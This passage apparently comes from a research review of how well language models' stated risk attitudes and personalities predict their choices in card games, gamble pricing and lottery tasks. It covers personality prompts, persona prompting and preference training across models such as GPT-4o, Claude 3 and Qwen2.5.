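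Noise makes the separate-session result harder to interpret. The models' answers about the card game were the least repeatable of any task, with a correlation of only 0.23 between sessions, compared with 0.41 for their card choices. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the highest possible correlation between answers and choices is √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31, and the observed 0.12 is more than a third of that. The true maximum is probably somewhat higher, because one of the two sessions behind each figure included priming and the other did not. Better items could therefore reveal a closer link, particularly since the three intention items did not agree very well with one another.

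Another difficulty is that the researchers seem to have scored each game in the separate sessions twice, once against each strategy, because the game itself contained no strategy. A model that turns over nine cards scores 0.72 as a loss-averse player and 0.28 as a gain-seeking one. If it always rates the loss-averse strategy slightly higher than the gain-seeking one, its correlation will be positive even if its ratings and card choices never vary from run to run. That correlation would reflect real agreement between words and actions, since the model prefers the strategy it follows, but it would not help predict which of the model's runs will be riskier.

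### Thirty characters

Repeated runs of one model show little real variation, so Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 character descriptions, using each one in both the questionnaire session and the game session. The characters included a racing driver, a youth pastor who plays video games and an older judge who struggles with digital evidence.

Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent. Across all four tasks, the correlation between a model's stated intentions in the two kinds of session rose from 0.53 to 0.67. For openness it rose from 0.01, which is almost pure noise, to 0.61. But the correlation between intentions and card choices did not improve. In separate sessions it was 0.10 with characters and 0.12 without, and the interval for the change runs from −0.18 to 0.13. In the same session it fell from 0.22 to 0.13, also within the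 margin of error.

Openness may be an exception. With characters, its correlation with turning over more cards in the same session was 0.21, compared with 0.06 without them. This increase was significant in one statistical test but not in another. The researchers ran 16 such comparisons, so about one should look significant by chance, and they call the result no more than suggestive.

This was a fairly weak test of whether a character's attitude to risk carries over to its choices, because the researchers selected descriptions that differed as much as possible in wording, without regard to risk. A racing driver suggests boldness, but it is hard to say how many cards a set designer or a buyer of animal-friendly products should turn over. The characters increased the spread of stated intentions by about a quarter, which was not statistically significant. In separate sessions, the choice of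 model accounted for about 80% of the variation in card choices, leaving at most 20% for the characters and chance combined.

*Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar split in longer conversations, using observers' ratings instead of a game. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the self-reports of models playing strongly marked personas rose by only 0.20 points on average, while observers' ratings of how strongly they showed the persona fell by 3.50. A model can apparently keep describing its assigned persona while acting less and less like it.

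### The practical value of a weak correlation

Correlations of 0.12 and 0.22 are ordinary by the standards of psychology. Weinerová, Szűcs and Ioannidis (2022), in *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, collected 12,412 correlations by hand and found a median of 0.17, with the middle half between 0.08 and 0.33. For an everyday comparison, *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* gives a correlation of about 0.11 between taking an antihistamine and having a runny nose.

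Such correlations help very little in predicting a single case. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, divides people into low, medium and high thirds on each of two measures. Someone in the top third on one measure has a 39% chance of being in the top third on the other if the correlation is 0.15, and a 44% chance if it is 0.25. With no correlation, the chance is 33%. Interpolation gives about 38% for a correlation of 0.12 and 42% for 0.22.

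Suppose a bank asks a trading model about its intentions before every run and flags the third of runs with the boldest answers. At a correlation of 0.12, about 38 of every 100 flagged runs would be among the riskiest third, only five more than random selection would give. At either correlation, using the answers would reduce the bank's typical error in predicting a run's risk by less than 3%.

The effects of a small correlation can add up over many decisions. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* describes even a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential before long. If the bank kept only the third of runs with the most cautious stated intentions, it would reduce the average risk by about 0.13 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.12, and by 0.24 with a correlation of 0.22. Over thousands of trades, that reduction might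 be worthwhile. But this assumes that the correlation reflects differences between runs, and some or all of the 0.12 found in separate sessions may come from a constant preference for one strategy over the other.

The bank also couldn't count on getting the higher figure by asking its questions in the same session as the trading. If trading resembles the card game, a few questions about a gain-seeking strategy could make the model trade far more boldly. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for safety tests meant to predict behaviour in use. The card counts support that advice better than the correlations do.

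These correlations also don't help a bank choose between models, because they only describe variation within one model. There is little evidence from comparisons across models. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as the theory predicts (p = 0.003). However, this was one of eight such comparisons, each with only 11 models, and the only other statistically significant one contradicted the theory. Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless consider self-reports useful for selecting models.

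For a task this short, the bank would do better to watch the model play than to ask what it intends to do. The experiment made about 103,000 calls to the models and cost about $200, so 20 rounds of cards cost roughly four cents. Behaviour in one game correlated at 0.41 with behaviour in another under the same settings, even though one of the two games followed a questionnaire. Intentions stated in a separate session correlated with play at 0.12. Asking would make more sense for behaviour that is expensive or dangerous to test, such as months of trading with real money, but nobody has shown that stated intentions predict such behaviour.

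## Personality prompts and the price models put on gambles

Although telling models to be disciplined had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over, telling them to be imaginative and curious can change the prices they put on gambles. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) found this most clearly with GPT-4o in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*. Most of the team works at NatWest, a British bank, and they hope to build financial simulations using models with realistic attitudes to risk. Their results are the strongest evidence that a trait prompt can affect risky choices as well as questionnaire answers. But the same prompts had the opposite effect on some other models, and they may have changed how accurately GPT-4o priced gambles more than its willingness to take risks.

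### How prospect theory explains a price

The CRRA formula describes a chooser's attitude to risk with one number, which is not enough to describe people. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, participants put a median price of $36 on a 50% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $50. They put a median price of $14 on a 5% chance of $100, nearly three times its expected value. The same people therefore looked risk-averse when the chance of winning was 50% and risk-seeking when it was 5%.

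Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory explains this by distorting probabilities as well as amounts of money. In the form that Hartley and colleagues use, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is

V = w(p₁) × v(x₁) + w(p₂) × v(x₂)

where v is the value function for money and w the weighting function for probabilities:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

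If the chooser weights probabilities accurately, α equals 1 − θ in the CRRA formula, so an α below 1 means risk aversion for gains. For losses, a β below 1 instead means risk seeking. Someone with a β of 0.69 would pay only about $37 to escape an even chance of losing $100. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. If λ is 2 and α and β are equal, a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size. When γ is below 1, the chooser gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Researchers estimate γ separately for gains and losses.

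For a single prize of x dollars, these formulas give a certainty equivalent of

c = x × w(p)^(1/α)

Tversky and Kahneman's median values for gains were α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. With that γ, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.42 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.13, so the two tickets are worth about $37 and $10. With α alone, the first ticket would be worth $45, so probability weighting accounts for most of the human discount on it.

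### Asking for a price in character

Hartley and colleagues asked each model directly for the smallest amount of money it would accept instead of taking a gamble, or the most negative amount if the gamble had a negative expected value. The prompt encouraged the model to think step by step, and the model had to give a reason before its answer. They used 56 gambles from a large public dataset that contains no human prices a model could have memorised. They repeated each set of questions up to 15 times and found the values of α, β, λ and γ that best reproduced the model's prices.

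To give the model a personality, the researchers put a first-person description before the task and told the model to respond in a way that matched it. The description listed adjectives for one Big Five trait, all at the same strength. For openness there were 12 pairs of opposites, including unimaginative and imaginative, predictable and spontaneous, and socially conservative and socially progressive. Each pair has a nine-level scale. For the first pair, level 1 is "extremely unimaginative", level 3 is "unimaginative", level 5 is "neither unimaginative nor imaginative", level 7 is "imaginative" and level 9 is "extremely imaginative". The researchers tested only four or five of the nine levels.

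Before adding any personality, they checked how the models priced gambles by default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all came out close to risk-neutral, with values near 1 for every number in the formula. GPT-4o's α was 0.99. An earlier preprint of *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* compares its median prices with those of Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers:

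| Gamble | Expected value | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of $100 | $5 | $5 | $14 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $50 | $36 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $95 | $95 | $78 |
| 1% chance of $400 | $4 | $4 | $12 |
| 50% chance of losing $100 | −$50 | −$50 | −$42 |

GPT-4o's default prices differed from the expected value on only a handful of gambles, and usually by very little. A model that reasons step by step and has to name an amount will naturally multiply the prize by its probability, so these prices may be better evidence that GPT-4o can multiply than that it is risk-neutral.

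Hartley and colleagues also gave the models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. All the models tested scored higher than a human sample on openness, and they were generally more conscientious and agreeable and less neurotic. The researchers argue that GPT-4o's scores fit its prices, but their reasoning is too flexible to count as a test. They treat an α of 0.99 as bold in discussing openness, because people's α is lower, and as cautious in discussing conscientiousness, because it is below 1. They also describe GPT-4o's low neuroticism as a mismatch with its prices in the preprint, but as a match in the published version. One model with one set of scores can't show how traits and prices are related, which is why the experiment with personality prompts matters.

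### Openness and the price of a gamble

GPT-4o's α tended to be higher when the model was prompted to play a more open character. The preprint reports an ordinary correlation of 0.63 between the prompted level of openness and α. The published version reports a rank correlation of 0.52, which measures how consistently α rises with openness, whether or not the rise is linear.

| Prompted trait | Correlation with α, preprint | Rank correlation with α, published |
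|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63* | 0.52* |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | 0.28* | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Neuroticism | 0.01 | −0.03 |

Only openness had a significant effect in both versions. Openness also went with a higher β (0.44 in both), so GPT-4o was less likely to gamble to avoid a loss when prompted to be more open. Hartley and colleagues cite research in which open people likewise took more risks for gains and fewer to avoid losses.

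For someone who wants to use such a prompt, the change in dollars matters more than the correlation. In the preprint's straight-line fit, α rises by 0.039 per level of openness, or about 0.31 from level 1 to level 9. If α is 0.69 at level 1 and 1 at level 9, and we ignore probability weighting, a 50% chance of $100 is worth 100 × 0.5^(1/α). The least open character would then sell the ticket for about $37, close to the median volunteer's price in 1992, while the most open one would want its expected value of $50. These prices are an illustration, not figures from the experiment, but they suggest a substantial effect.

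Personality prompts could make GPT-4o more cautious than its default, but none made it risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses. Hartley and colleagues warn designers of simulations that personality prompts alone could not produce either attitude. Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, was risk-averse for gains at low levels of openness and risk-seeking for gains at high levels.

Agreeableness had its largest effect on λ, with a rank correlation of −0.44, which would mean that agreeable characters care less about losses. But the captions say that these estimates come from gambles that don't mix gains with losses, and such gambles contain no information about λ. If c is the sure loss that a chooser would accept instead of an even chance of losing $100, then

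λ × c^β = 0.5 × λ × 100^β

and λ cancels. Hartley and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work, and they chose their dataset because it includes mixed gambles. The captions may simply be wrong, but until someone settles that, the results for λ deserve little weight.

### Bolder, or better at arithmetic?

The 12 adjective pairs for openness include "unintelligent"/"intelligent" and "unanalytical"/"analytical". At level 1, GPT-4o therefore plays someone extremely unintelligent and unanalytical, and its prices move away from the expected value, while at level 9 it plays someone extremely intelligent, and its prices stay close to the expected value. This pattern would be expected if the prompt changed how well the character calculates but not its taste for risk. It would also explain the ceiling, because a character who calculates perfectly arrives at an α of 1 and has no reason to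 go higher.

The results for extraversion support the same conclusion. Its adjectives include "timid" and "bold", and "unadventurous" and "adventurous and daring", which describe risk-taking far more directly than "imaginative" does. If GPT-4o were basing its prices on the character's appetite for risk, extraversion should have had the largest effect, but its correlation with α was less than half that of openness.

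There is also evidence against this explanation. The adjectives for low conscientiousness include "careless" and "negligent", which should also lead to bad arithmetic, yet conscientiousness had no clear effect on α. Perhaps careless characters make errors in both directions, which would leave the average unchanged. The explanation fits Claude 3 Sonnet less well, because its prices for gains rose above the expected value when it played a very open character, and better arithmetic would have kept them at the expected value. Rerunning the experiment without the words about intelligence in the prompt would help settle whether the explanation holds for GPT-4o.

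### The same prompt in other models

Hartley and colleagues gave the openness prompts to seven models, all released by mid-2024. A positive correlation between openness and α means that more open characters took more risk for gains, and a positive correlation between openness and β means that they took less risk for losses, both of which match the human pattern.

| Model | Openness and α | Openness and β |
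|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* |

The effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash was about as strong as on GPT-4o, but in the opposite direction. If a bank tested its prompts on GPT-4o and then switched to Gemini 1.5 Flash, describing its simulated investors as more open could make them more risk-averse.

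The researchers suggest that advanced models reproduce the human pattern and that smaller versions lose it when developers train them to imitate larger ones. This fits the results for OpenAI's two GPT-4o models and the two Claude models, but not for Gemini, where the larger model also reversed the pattern. The arithmetic explanation could in principle account for both the human pattern and its reverse, if some models price gambles too low when playing unintelligent characters and others price them too high.

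In the preprint, the α of GPT-4 Turbo, the older OpenAI model, fell by 0.096 per level of openness, a statistically significant fall more than twice the size of GPT-4o's rise. The published rank correlation is only −0.17 and not significant. Either figure alone can be misleading, because α mostly rose with openness from level 1 to level 3 and again from level 5 to level 9, but dropped between levels 3 and 5. Made-up α values of 1.6 and 1.7 for the first two levels and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for the other three would rise within each group and still give an overall slope of −0.10.

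Levels 1 and 3 use only the low words, such as "socially conservative", and the drop comes at level 5, where the high words first appear. Hartley and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo responds to "very" and "extremely" as a person would, but doesn't treat opposite adjectives as two ends of one scale. Strengthening an adjective would therefore shift the model's appetite for risk in the expected direction, while replacing it with its opposite would shift it the wrong way.

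### Telling a model to be risk-averse

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tried to change GPT-4's attitude to risk through direct instructions rather than by describing an imaginative character. They told it to be risk-seeking, to be risk-averse or not to be risk-averse, and gave it similar instructions about losses. None of these instructions reliably produced the intended change. The instruction to be risk-averse shifted the value function only slightly for gains, and some instructions shifted it in the wrong direction for losses. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help much either.

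When Ross and colleagues showed GPT-4 one gamble with a set of risk-averse or loss-averse answers, its other answers moved in that direction. They varied the order of the sure amounts so that the model could not copy the example. GPT-4 could evidently price gambles cautiously, so inability does not explain why it failed to follow the plain instruction. Adding a second example, so that the model saw one gain and one loss, weakened or removed the effect, apparently because GPT-4 confused the two.

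The researchers also told GPT-4 to play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen. Playing a teenager or a senior made it less loss-averse but did not change its risk aversion. The pattern was different when it advised people of these ages, and it recommended less loss aversion to seniors than to the other two groups. A bank that tested a model as an adviser would therefore learn little about how it would trade when playing a client.

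Ross and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to describe its own risk attitude under these instructions. When told to be risk-seeking, it would quite possibly have called itself risk-seeking, which would have clearly conflicted with the prices it put on gambles. The closest they come to comparing the two is their observation that GPT-4 Turbo acted against its stated strategy and took more risk than usual in the cases where it evaluated losses unreliably. They also acknowledge that their method assumes models would do what they say they would do.

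Their way of measuring prices may have hidden some effects. They gave each model a list of seven sure amounts to accept or reject, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, of the nine models they tried, answered consistently enough to analyse. The prompt also included each gamble's expected value, which could have pulled prices towards it. When Hartley and colleagues tried this method with personality prompts, the models often accepted or rejected all seven amounts, which was one reason Hartley and colleagues asked for a price directly.

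### Four hundred invented investors

A prompt can also describe a character with a job and hobbies. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had another language model write 400 short biographies of people aged 20 to 60, half of them men and half women. One describes a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading. They gave the biographies to two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and had the models do three tasks.

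In the first task, the model labelled the person's attitude as an investor as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the second, it pretended to be the person and divided $10 between a fund of US shares and government bonds. In the third, it compared gambles with seven sure amounts, as in the method of Ross and colleagues, and the researchers fitted prospect theory to the answers. The first task is not quite a self-report, because the model is judging someone else, but its label can be compared with the choices for the same character.

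| Average result | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Dollars put into shares | 6.33 | 5.11 | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| α from the gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The labels show a very large difference between men and women, the investments show a moderate one, and the gambles show none. Age shows a similar pattern. Llama called 54% of people in their twenties risk-averse and 72% of those in their fifties, and the amount it put into shares fell from $6.51 to $4.31, but α hardly changed. The labels also poorly predict the size of the effect on investments. OLMo distinguished between men and women more sharply than Llama did when labelling them, but less sharply when investing for them.

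Liu and colleagues conclude that models can match a persona in simple decisions but do worse in complex ones. The published version, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), reaches the same conclusion and introduces the Risk Disparity Score, which measures how well a model's risk preferences fit the persona.

Complexity may not be the whole explanation, because the third task also measured risk attitudes coarsely. In the sample question, the gamble pays $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise, for an expected value of $130. The seven sure amounts include $141.42 and $125.99, with none in between. A risk-neutral chooser would take $141.42 over the gamble but prefer the gamble to $125.99. So would a chooser with the typical human θ of 0.32, who values the gamble at about $127.70. A persona would answer differently only if its θ were above about 0.56 (more cautious) or below about −1.4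 (bolder), so a model could give its personas quite different attitudes to risk and still answer this question the same way for each.

The fitting method, as Liu and colleagues print it, would also make differences between personas look several times smaller than they are. It compares the price in dollars directly with the gamble's value V, without converting that value back into dollars. If someone prices an even chance of $100 at $37, then with the conversion, and ignoring probability weighting, α is 0.69. Without the conversion, the equation is 0.5 × 100^α = 37, and α is 0.93. Still, men and women differed by only about 0.0001 for OLMo, so the personas can't have affected its recorded answers very much.

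The researchers then trained both models to prefer statements about risk that suited the persona. For a risk-seeking persona, the training favoured a statement that risky bets feel thrilling over one that preferred low-risk options. This tests fairly directly whether changing what a model says about risk also changes the prices it puts on gambles. For gains it barely did. With personas written to be bold about everything, Llama's α went from 1.208 to 1.213. The loss parameters moved more, with λ falling from 0.42 to 0.16, and the published version also reports that the loss parameters improved.

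Part of that improvement is doubtful. Liu and colleagues expect risk seekers to have a high β, so they count a rise from 1.14 to 1.24 as progress for the bold personas. But in prospect theory, a higher β means more aversion to risk when all the outcomes are losses, and Ross and colleagues interpret it the same way. The fall in λ is in the right direction, so the two changes partly offset each other.

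### Why prices can move when cards do not

These findings are compatible with the self-regulation prompt's lack of a reliable effect on the card task. Conscientiousness, whose adjectives include "self-disciplined", "organized" and "thorough", is the trait closest to self-regulation, and it had no significant effect on GPT-4o's α either. The trait that did change prices was openness, and Han and colleagues did not use an openness prompt in their card experiment.

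The prompts also differed in strength. Han and colleagues compared a disciplined character with the model's default, which is already fairly conscientious, while Hartley and colleagues compared opposite extremes. Even if openness had the same effect in both experiments, it would be easier to detect between "extremely unimaginative" and "extremely imaginative" prompts than between an "imaginative" prompt and no instruction.

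A personality prompt also has more room to influence the answer in the pricing task than in the card task. When pricing a ticket, the model wrote out its reasons first, so it could work out what an unimaginative person would want for it, whereas in the card task it had to reply with a number alone. Prices can also reflect small changes, such as a dollar, and averaging over 56 gambles removes much of the noise. Models can choose one gamble while pricing another higher, so a prompt that raises prices need not make a model choose riskier options or turn over more cards. Hartley and colleagues did not test choices between gambles.

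The choice of model also matters. The twelve models in the card experiment were mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, while the clearest effects on prices came from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. The openness effect also changed sign between models, which makes it more plausible that pooling the models hid real effects in the card experiment.

We can't tell from these experiments whether prompts change questionnaire answers more than choices, or by how much. The correlation of 0.63 isn't comparable to the human correlation of 0.06 between questionnaires and tasks, because Hartley and colleagues chose how far apart the levels of openness were, and a wider spread produces a higher correlation. In the card experiment, the figures for questionnaire answers and for cards came from different regressions, so one can't simply be divided by the other.

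Both shifts can be measured in human standard deviations. The human exponents for gains mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 0.22, so a shift of 0.31 in α is about 1.4 human standard deviations. Suppose, for illustration, that the same prompts moved GPT-4o's openness score by five human standard deviations. Then α would have moved by 0.28 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in the openness score. In that case, the prompts would have changed the model's self-description much more than its prices, though the prices would still have changed considerably.

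The comparison would be more useful with a risk questionnaire in place of a general personality test. A bank, for example, needs to know whether a prompt that raises a model's self-reported willingness to take risks also raises the price the model will pay for a risky asset. To find out, it would have to ask for both under the same prompt, in separate sessions. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers lack principled ways to adjust a model's risk preferences to a user or a situation. The ceiling in GPT-4o and the reversals in other models are good reasons to consider training as an alternative to prompting.

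## Training a model on lottery choices and then giving it a risk questionnaire

Training a model to choose riskier lotteries can also make it describe itself as more willing to take risks, at least with money. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), Yikai Wang, Xiaocheng Li and Guanting Chen trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the choices of imaginary people with different attitudes to risk. The copy trained to make the riskiest choices had the highest DOSPERT risk-taking scores on financial items and rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other copies did. Its stated willingness to take other kinds of risk changed much less. The experiment lacks the controls needed to show whether the same attitude to risk produced both its lottery choices and its questionnaire answers.

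### Generating choices from a formula

The researchers started with pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had two possible payoffs and an expected value between $100 and $1,000, and the probability of the larger payoff was between 20% and 80%. They drew the smaller payoff at random and set the larger one to give the intended expected value. For example, if the expected value is $500, the smaller payoff is $200 and the larger payoff has a 40% probability, then the larger payoff must be $950. They made 10,000 pairs with equal expected values and 10,000 in which the expected values could differ.

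A utility formula then determined the answer to each pair. The researchers trained models on six versions of such formulas, but gave the questionnaires only to models trained on the three CRRA versions, with θ at −5, 0.71 and 1. Their CRRA formula subtracts a constant that does not affect how it ranks lotteries, so a negative θ still means risk seeking. The table shows the certainty equivalents for three lotteries, the second and third of which form one of the paper's sample questions.

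| | Even chance of $20 or $100 | 60% chance of $500, otherwise $200 | 30% chance of $1,000, otherwise $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $60 | $380 | $335 |
| θ = −5 | $89 | $459 | $818 |
| θ = 0.71 | $49 | $357 | $166 |
| θ = 1 | $45 | $347 | $123 |

The bold setting is extreme. Someone with a θ of −5 would choose the first lottery over a certain $85, and the third lottery over the second even though the third pays less on average. The two cautious settings are much closer to each other, and both are more cautious than a typical person, who has a θ of 0.32 and would value the first lottery at about $55. The bold copy should therefore differ greatly from the two cautious copies, which should differ only slightly from each other.

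### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Here the answers are just the letters A and B. Training makes the preferred letter more likely relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the original model as the starting point. For each question, it tries to reduce

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−s × (L_new − L_old))))

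L is the log odds of the preferred letter over the rejected one. L_new is its value in the model being trained, L_old is its value in the frozen copy, and s is a scale the researcher sets. Suppose the utility formula ranks B higher, but the original model gives B a probability of 40% and A 60%. Before training, L_new equals L_old and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of B to 80%, L_new goes from −0.41 to 1.39, and with s = 1 the loss falls to 0.15. The model is never given the utility formula or the word "risk-seeking", so it has to learn the pattern from many such pairs.

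The researchers compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which simply makes the correct letter more likely, on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models trained with DPO matched the formula's choices on new lotteries more often in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and formula, including all those with CRRA.

They then gave the DPO-trained models questions with four lotteries instead of two. The formula's choices include some randomness, so even a perfect imitator would not match all of them. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are:

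| Target | Two options, trained model | Two options, perfect imitator | Four options, trained model | Four options, perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −5 | 93.7% | 99.9% | 78.5% | 99.6% |
| θ = 0.71 | 89.5% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| θ = 1 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 79.4% | 86.2% |

Much of the training carried over, since random guessing among four options would score 25%. The bold copy lost the most, falling from 6 to 21 points below the perfect imitator. But the researchers do not report how the untrained model did on the four-option questions. A model that always picked the highest expected value would already agree with the cautious formulas on many questions, so some of the roughly 78% score for those targets may not come from training.

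### DOSPERT after training

The researchers gave DOSPERT only to Qwen2.5-7B and its three CRRA-trained copies. They gave the risk-taking and risk-perception forms separately, asked each item ten times, and averaged the answers.

The copies differed most on financial risk-taking, where the one trained with θ = −5 scored highest. The financial items include betting a day's income on a sporting event and investing in a speculative stock. The copies differed less on ethical, health, recreational and social risks. The θ = −5 copy consistently scored lowest on risk perception. The researchers plot these scores but don't report the numbers or test the differences, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation outside the financial domain is noise.

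The project page for *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* treats the concentration in financial items as the expected result of a real change in preference, and rejects the idea of one global control for risk. But a model that had only learnt to favour anything resembling a bet would show the same concentration.

The fall in perceived risk is more informative. In the CRRA formula, θ determines how much a chooser likes uncertain payoffs but doesn't affect how likely a bad outcome is, and the training questions stated all the odds. If training had changed only the model's taste for risk, its ratings of how dangerous things are should have stayed the same. In Weber and Blais's framework, seeing less danger is enough to make someone more willing to act, so the bold copy's higher risk-taking score doesn't necessarily mean that it minds danger less.

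### A shared disposition or a simpler shift

The lower perception scores do rule out the simple explanation that the copy trained with θ = −5 had just learnt to pick large numbers. It could get most of its lottery choices right by picking whichever option contained the largest prize. With the payoffs and odds used here, that rule always agrees with the formula's preference if one top prize is at least about 27% larger than the other. Such a model might also write larger numbers on a questionnaire, but then its scores would have risen on both forms.

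A tendency towards bolder or more carefree answers is harder to rule out. It would make the model rate itself as more likely to do something risky and rate it as less dangerous, which is the pattern the researchers found. Playing the part of a gambler would have the same effect, since gamblers presumably see less danger in gambling. Either could make the questionnaire answers change along with the lottery choices without the model consulting anything like a preference when answering.

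In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used similar training to make Gemma 3 12B consistently pick either the risky or the safe option in made-up scenarios, without labelling which was which. The model could then identify itself as risky or safe. The training had changed its internal activations in almost the same direction whatever it was reading, even a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers suggest that the model already had a general concept of risk that many tasks draw on, and that training pushed it towards that concept.

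This is evidence that self-reports and choices share a cause, but that cause may not be purely about risk. Of the ten words closest to one of the directions that made the model safe, six meant "lower", "less" or "reduction" in various languages. Only two were about caution, and at least one ("clarinet") was unrelated to either. On a scale where higher numbers mean bolder answers, a push towards "less" would look the same as a push towards caution.

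Training a model on risky choices does not seem to make it call itself reckless in every respect. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B to make risky choices by adding a very small set of adjustable weights to a single layer. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and where it stood on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). All its answers on the test set counted as accurate descriptions of its training. In a separate Qwen model, the direction learnt from risky choices had almost nothing in common with the one learnt from writing insecure code, and applying the risk direction made the model correctly describe insecure coding in at most 22% of answers.

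The useful controls in the DOSPERT experiment include the untrained model, targets on both sides of risk neutrality, and questions about non-financial risks and perceived danger. But the experiment lacks a copy trained on the same number of lottery questions with a risk-neutral target or random answers, which would show how the training itself affects questionnaire scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a nearly risk-neutral target as well as a cautious one, and its choices on new investments came close to each target, but they don't report giving it a questionnaire.

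Reversing the answer scale on the risk-taking form, so that 1 meant "extremely likely", would show whether the model was choosing bold answers or just large numbers. Questions that involve no risk, such as how likely the model is to enjoy a concert, would help detect a general tendency to say yes. Repeating the training from different random starts would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Another difficulty is that the Qwen2.5-7B that answered DOSPERT is a base model, with no training as an assistant. When a prompt asks how likely "you" are to bet a day's income, it is even less clear whose answer the model gives than it is with a chatbot.

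### Prompts change the questionnaire more than training does

The researchers also gave all six models the Grable–Lytton scale, a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance that John Grable and Ruth Lytton published in 1999. A total score of 23 to 28 counts as average, and 33 or more counts as high. The researchers compared neutral prompts with cautious and aggressive ones. A cautious prompt might tell the model to play a retiree who cannot afford losses, and an aggressive one might tell it to play a venture capitalist who is not afraid of losing everything. The table shows the changes from the neutral prompts, averaged over the six models.

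| Change made | Average change in score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive prompt | +10.8 | +3.4 to +21.9 |
| Cautious prompt | −6.6 | −11.0 to −2.9 |
| DPO training, θ = −5 | +3.6 | +2.6 to +5.4 |
| DPO training, θ = 0.71 | −0.4 | −1.5 to +0.8 |
| DPO training, θ = 1 | −0.9 | −1.6 to −0.3 |

In every model, the aggressive prompt raised the score more than training on extremely risky choices did. Scores rose most in the two instruction-tuned models, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct going from 22.7 to 44.6. Telling a model what character to play seems to be an effective way to change its self-reported risk attitude, much as prompts for discipline changed personality scores.

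Part of the training effect on this scale comes from a question that is itself a lottery choice rather than a self-description. It offers $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000, scored from 1 to 4 points in that order. A model that switched from the cash to the 5% chance would gain three points on this question alone, most of the average rise of 3.6. DOSPERT avoids this problem because its items ask about activities and give no odds or prizes.

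Showing the models examples of the target's choices failed. The researchers put up to 40 solved lottery questions in the prompt and told the model to follow the same attitude to risk, but adding more examples did not make its choices match the formula any better. Ross and colleagues had shifted GPT-4's answers with a single example, though they only needed it to become more cautious, while this test required the model to match a particular formula on new questions.

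The researchers conclude that training is the most stable and effective way to adjust a model's risk preference. This holds when training on lottery choices is compared with giving examples. For the retiree and venture capitalist prompts, they report questionnaire scores but no separate lottery results, so the comparison a bank would most like to see is missing. It is quite possible that those prompts also change choices a great deal.

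### Base models, instruction tuning and human feedback

Before any of this training, the researchers fitted utility formulas to each model's own lottery choices and tested the best formula on choices not used in the fitting. It correctly predicted 93.9% of these for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 82.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 69.6% and 74.9% for the corresponding base models. They conclude that instruction tuning makes choices more consistent with standard utility theory, while base models and models trained with human feedback fit it less well.

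The paper offers little support for its claim about human feedback. It describes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as trained to align with human preferences, yet counts it among the instruction-tuned models. The remaining two models, which did poorly at 73.7% and 60.1%, are a mathematics model and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Elsewhere the paper calls them reasoning models. All the models had to answer within 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, which leaves a reasoning model little room to reason. The larger reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly followed expected value.

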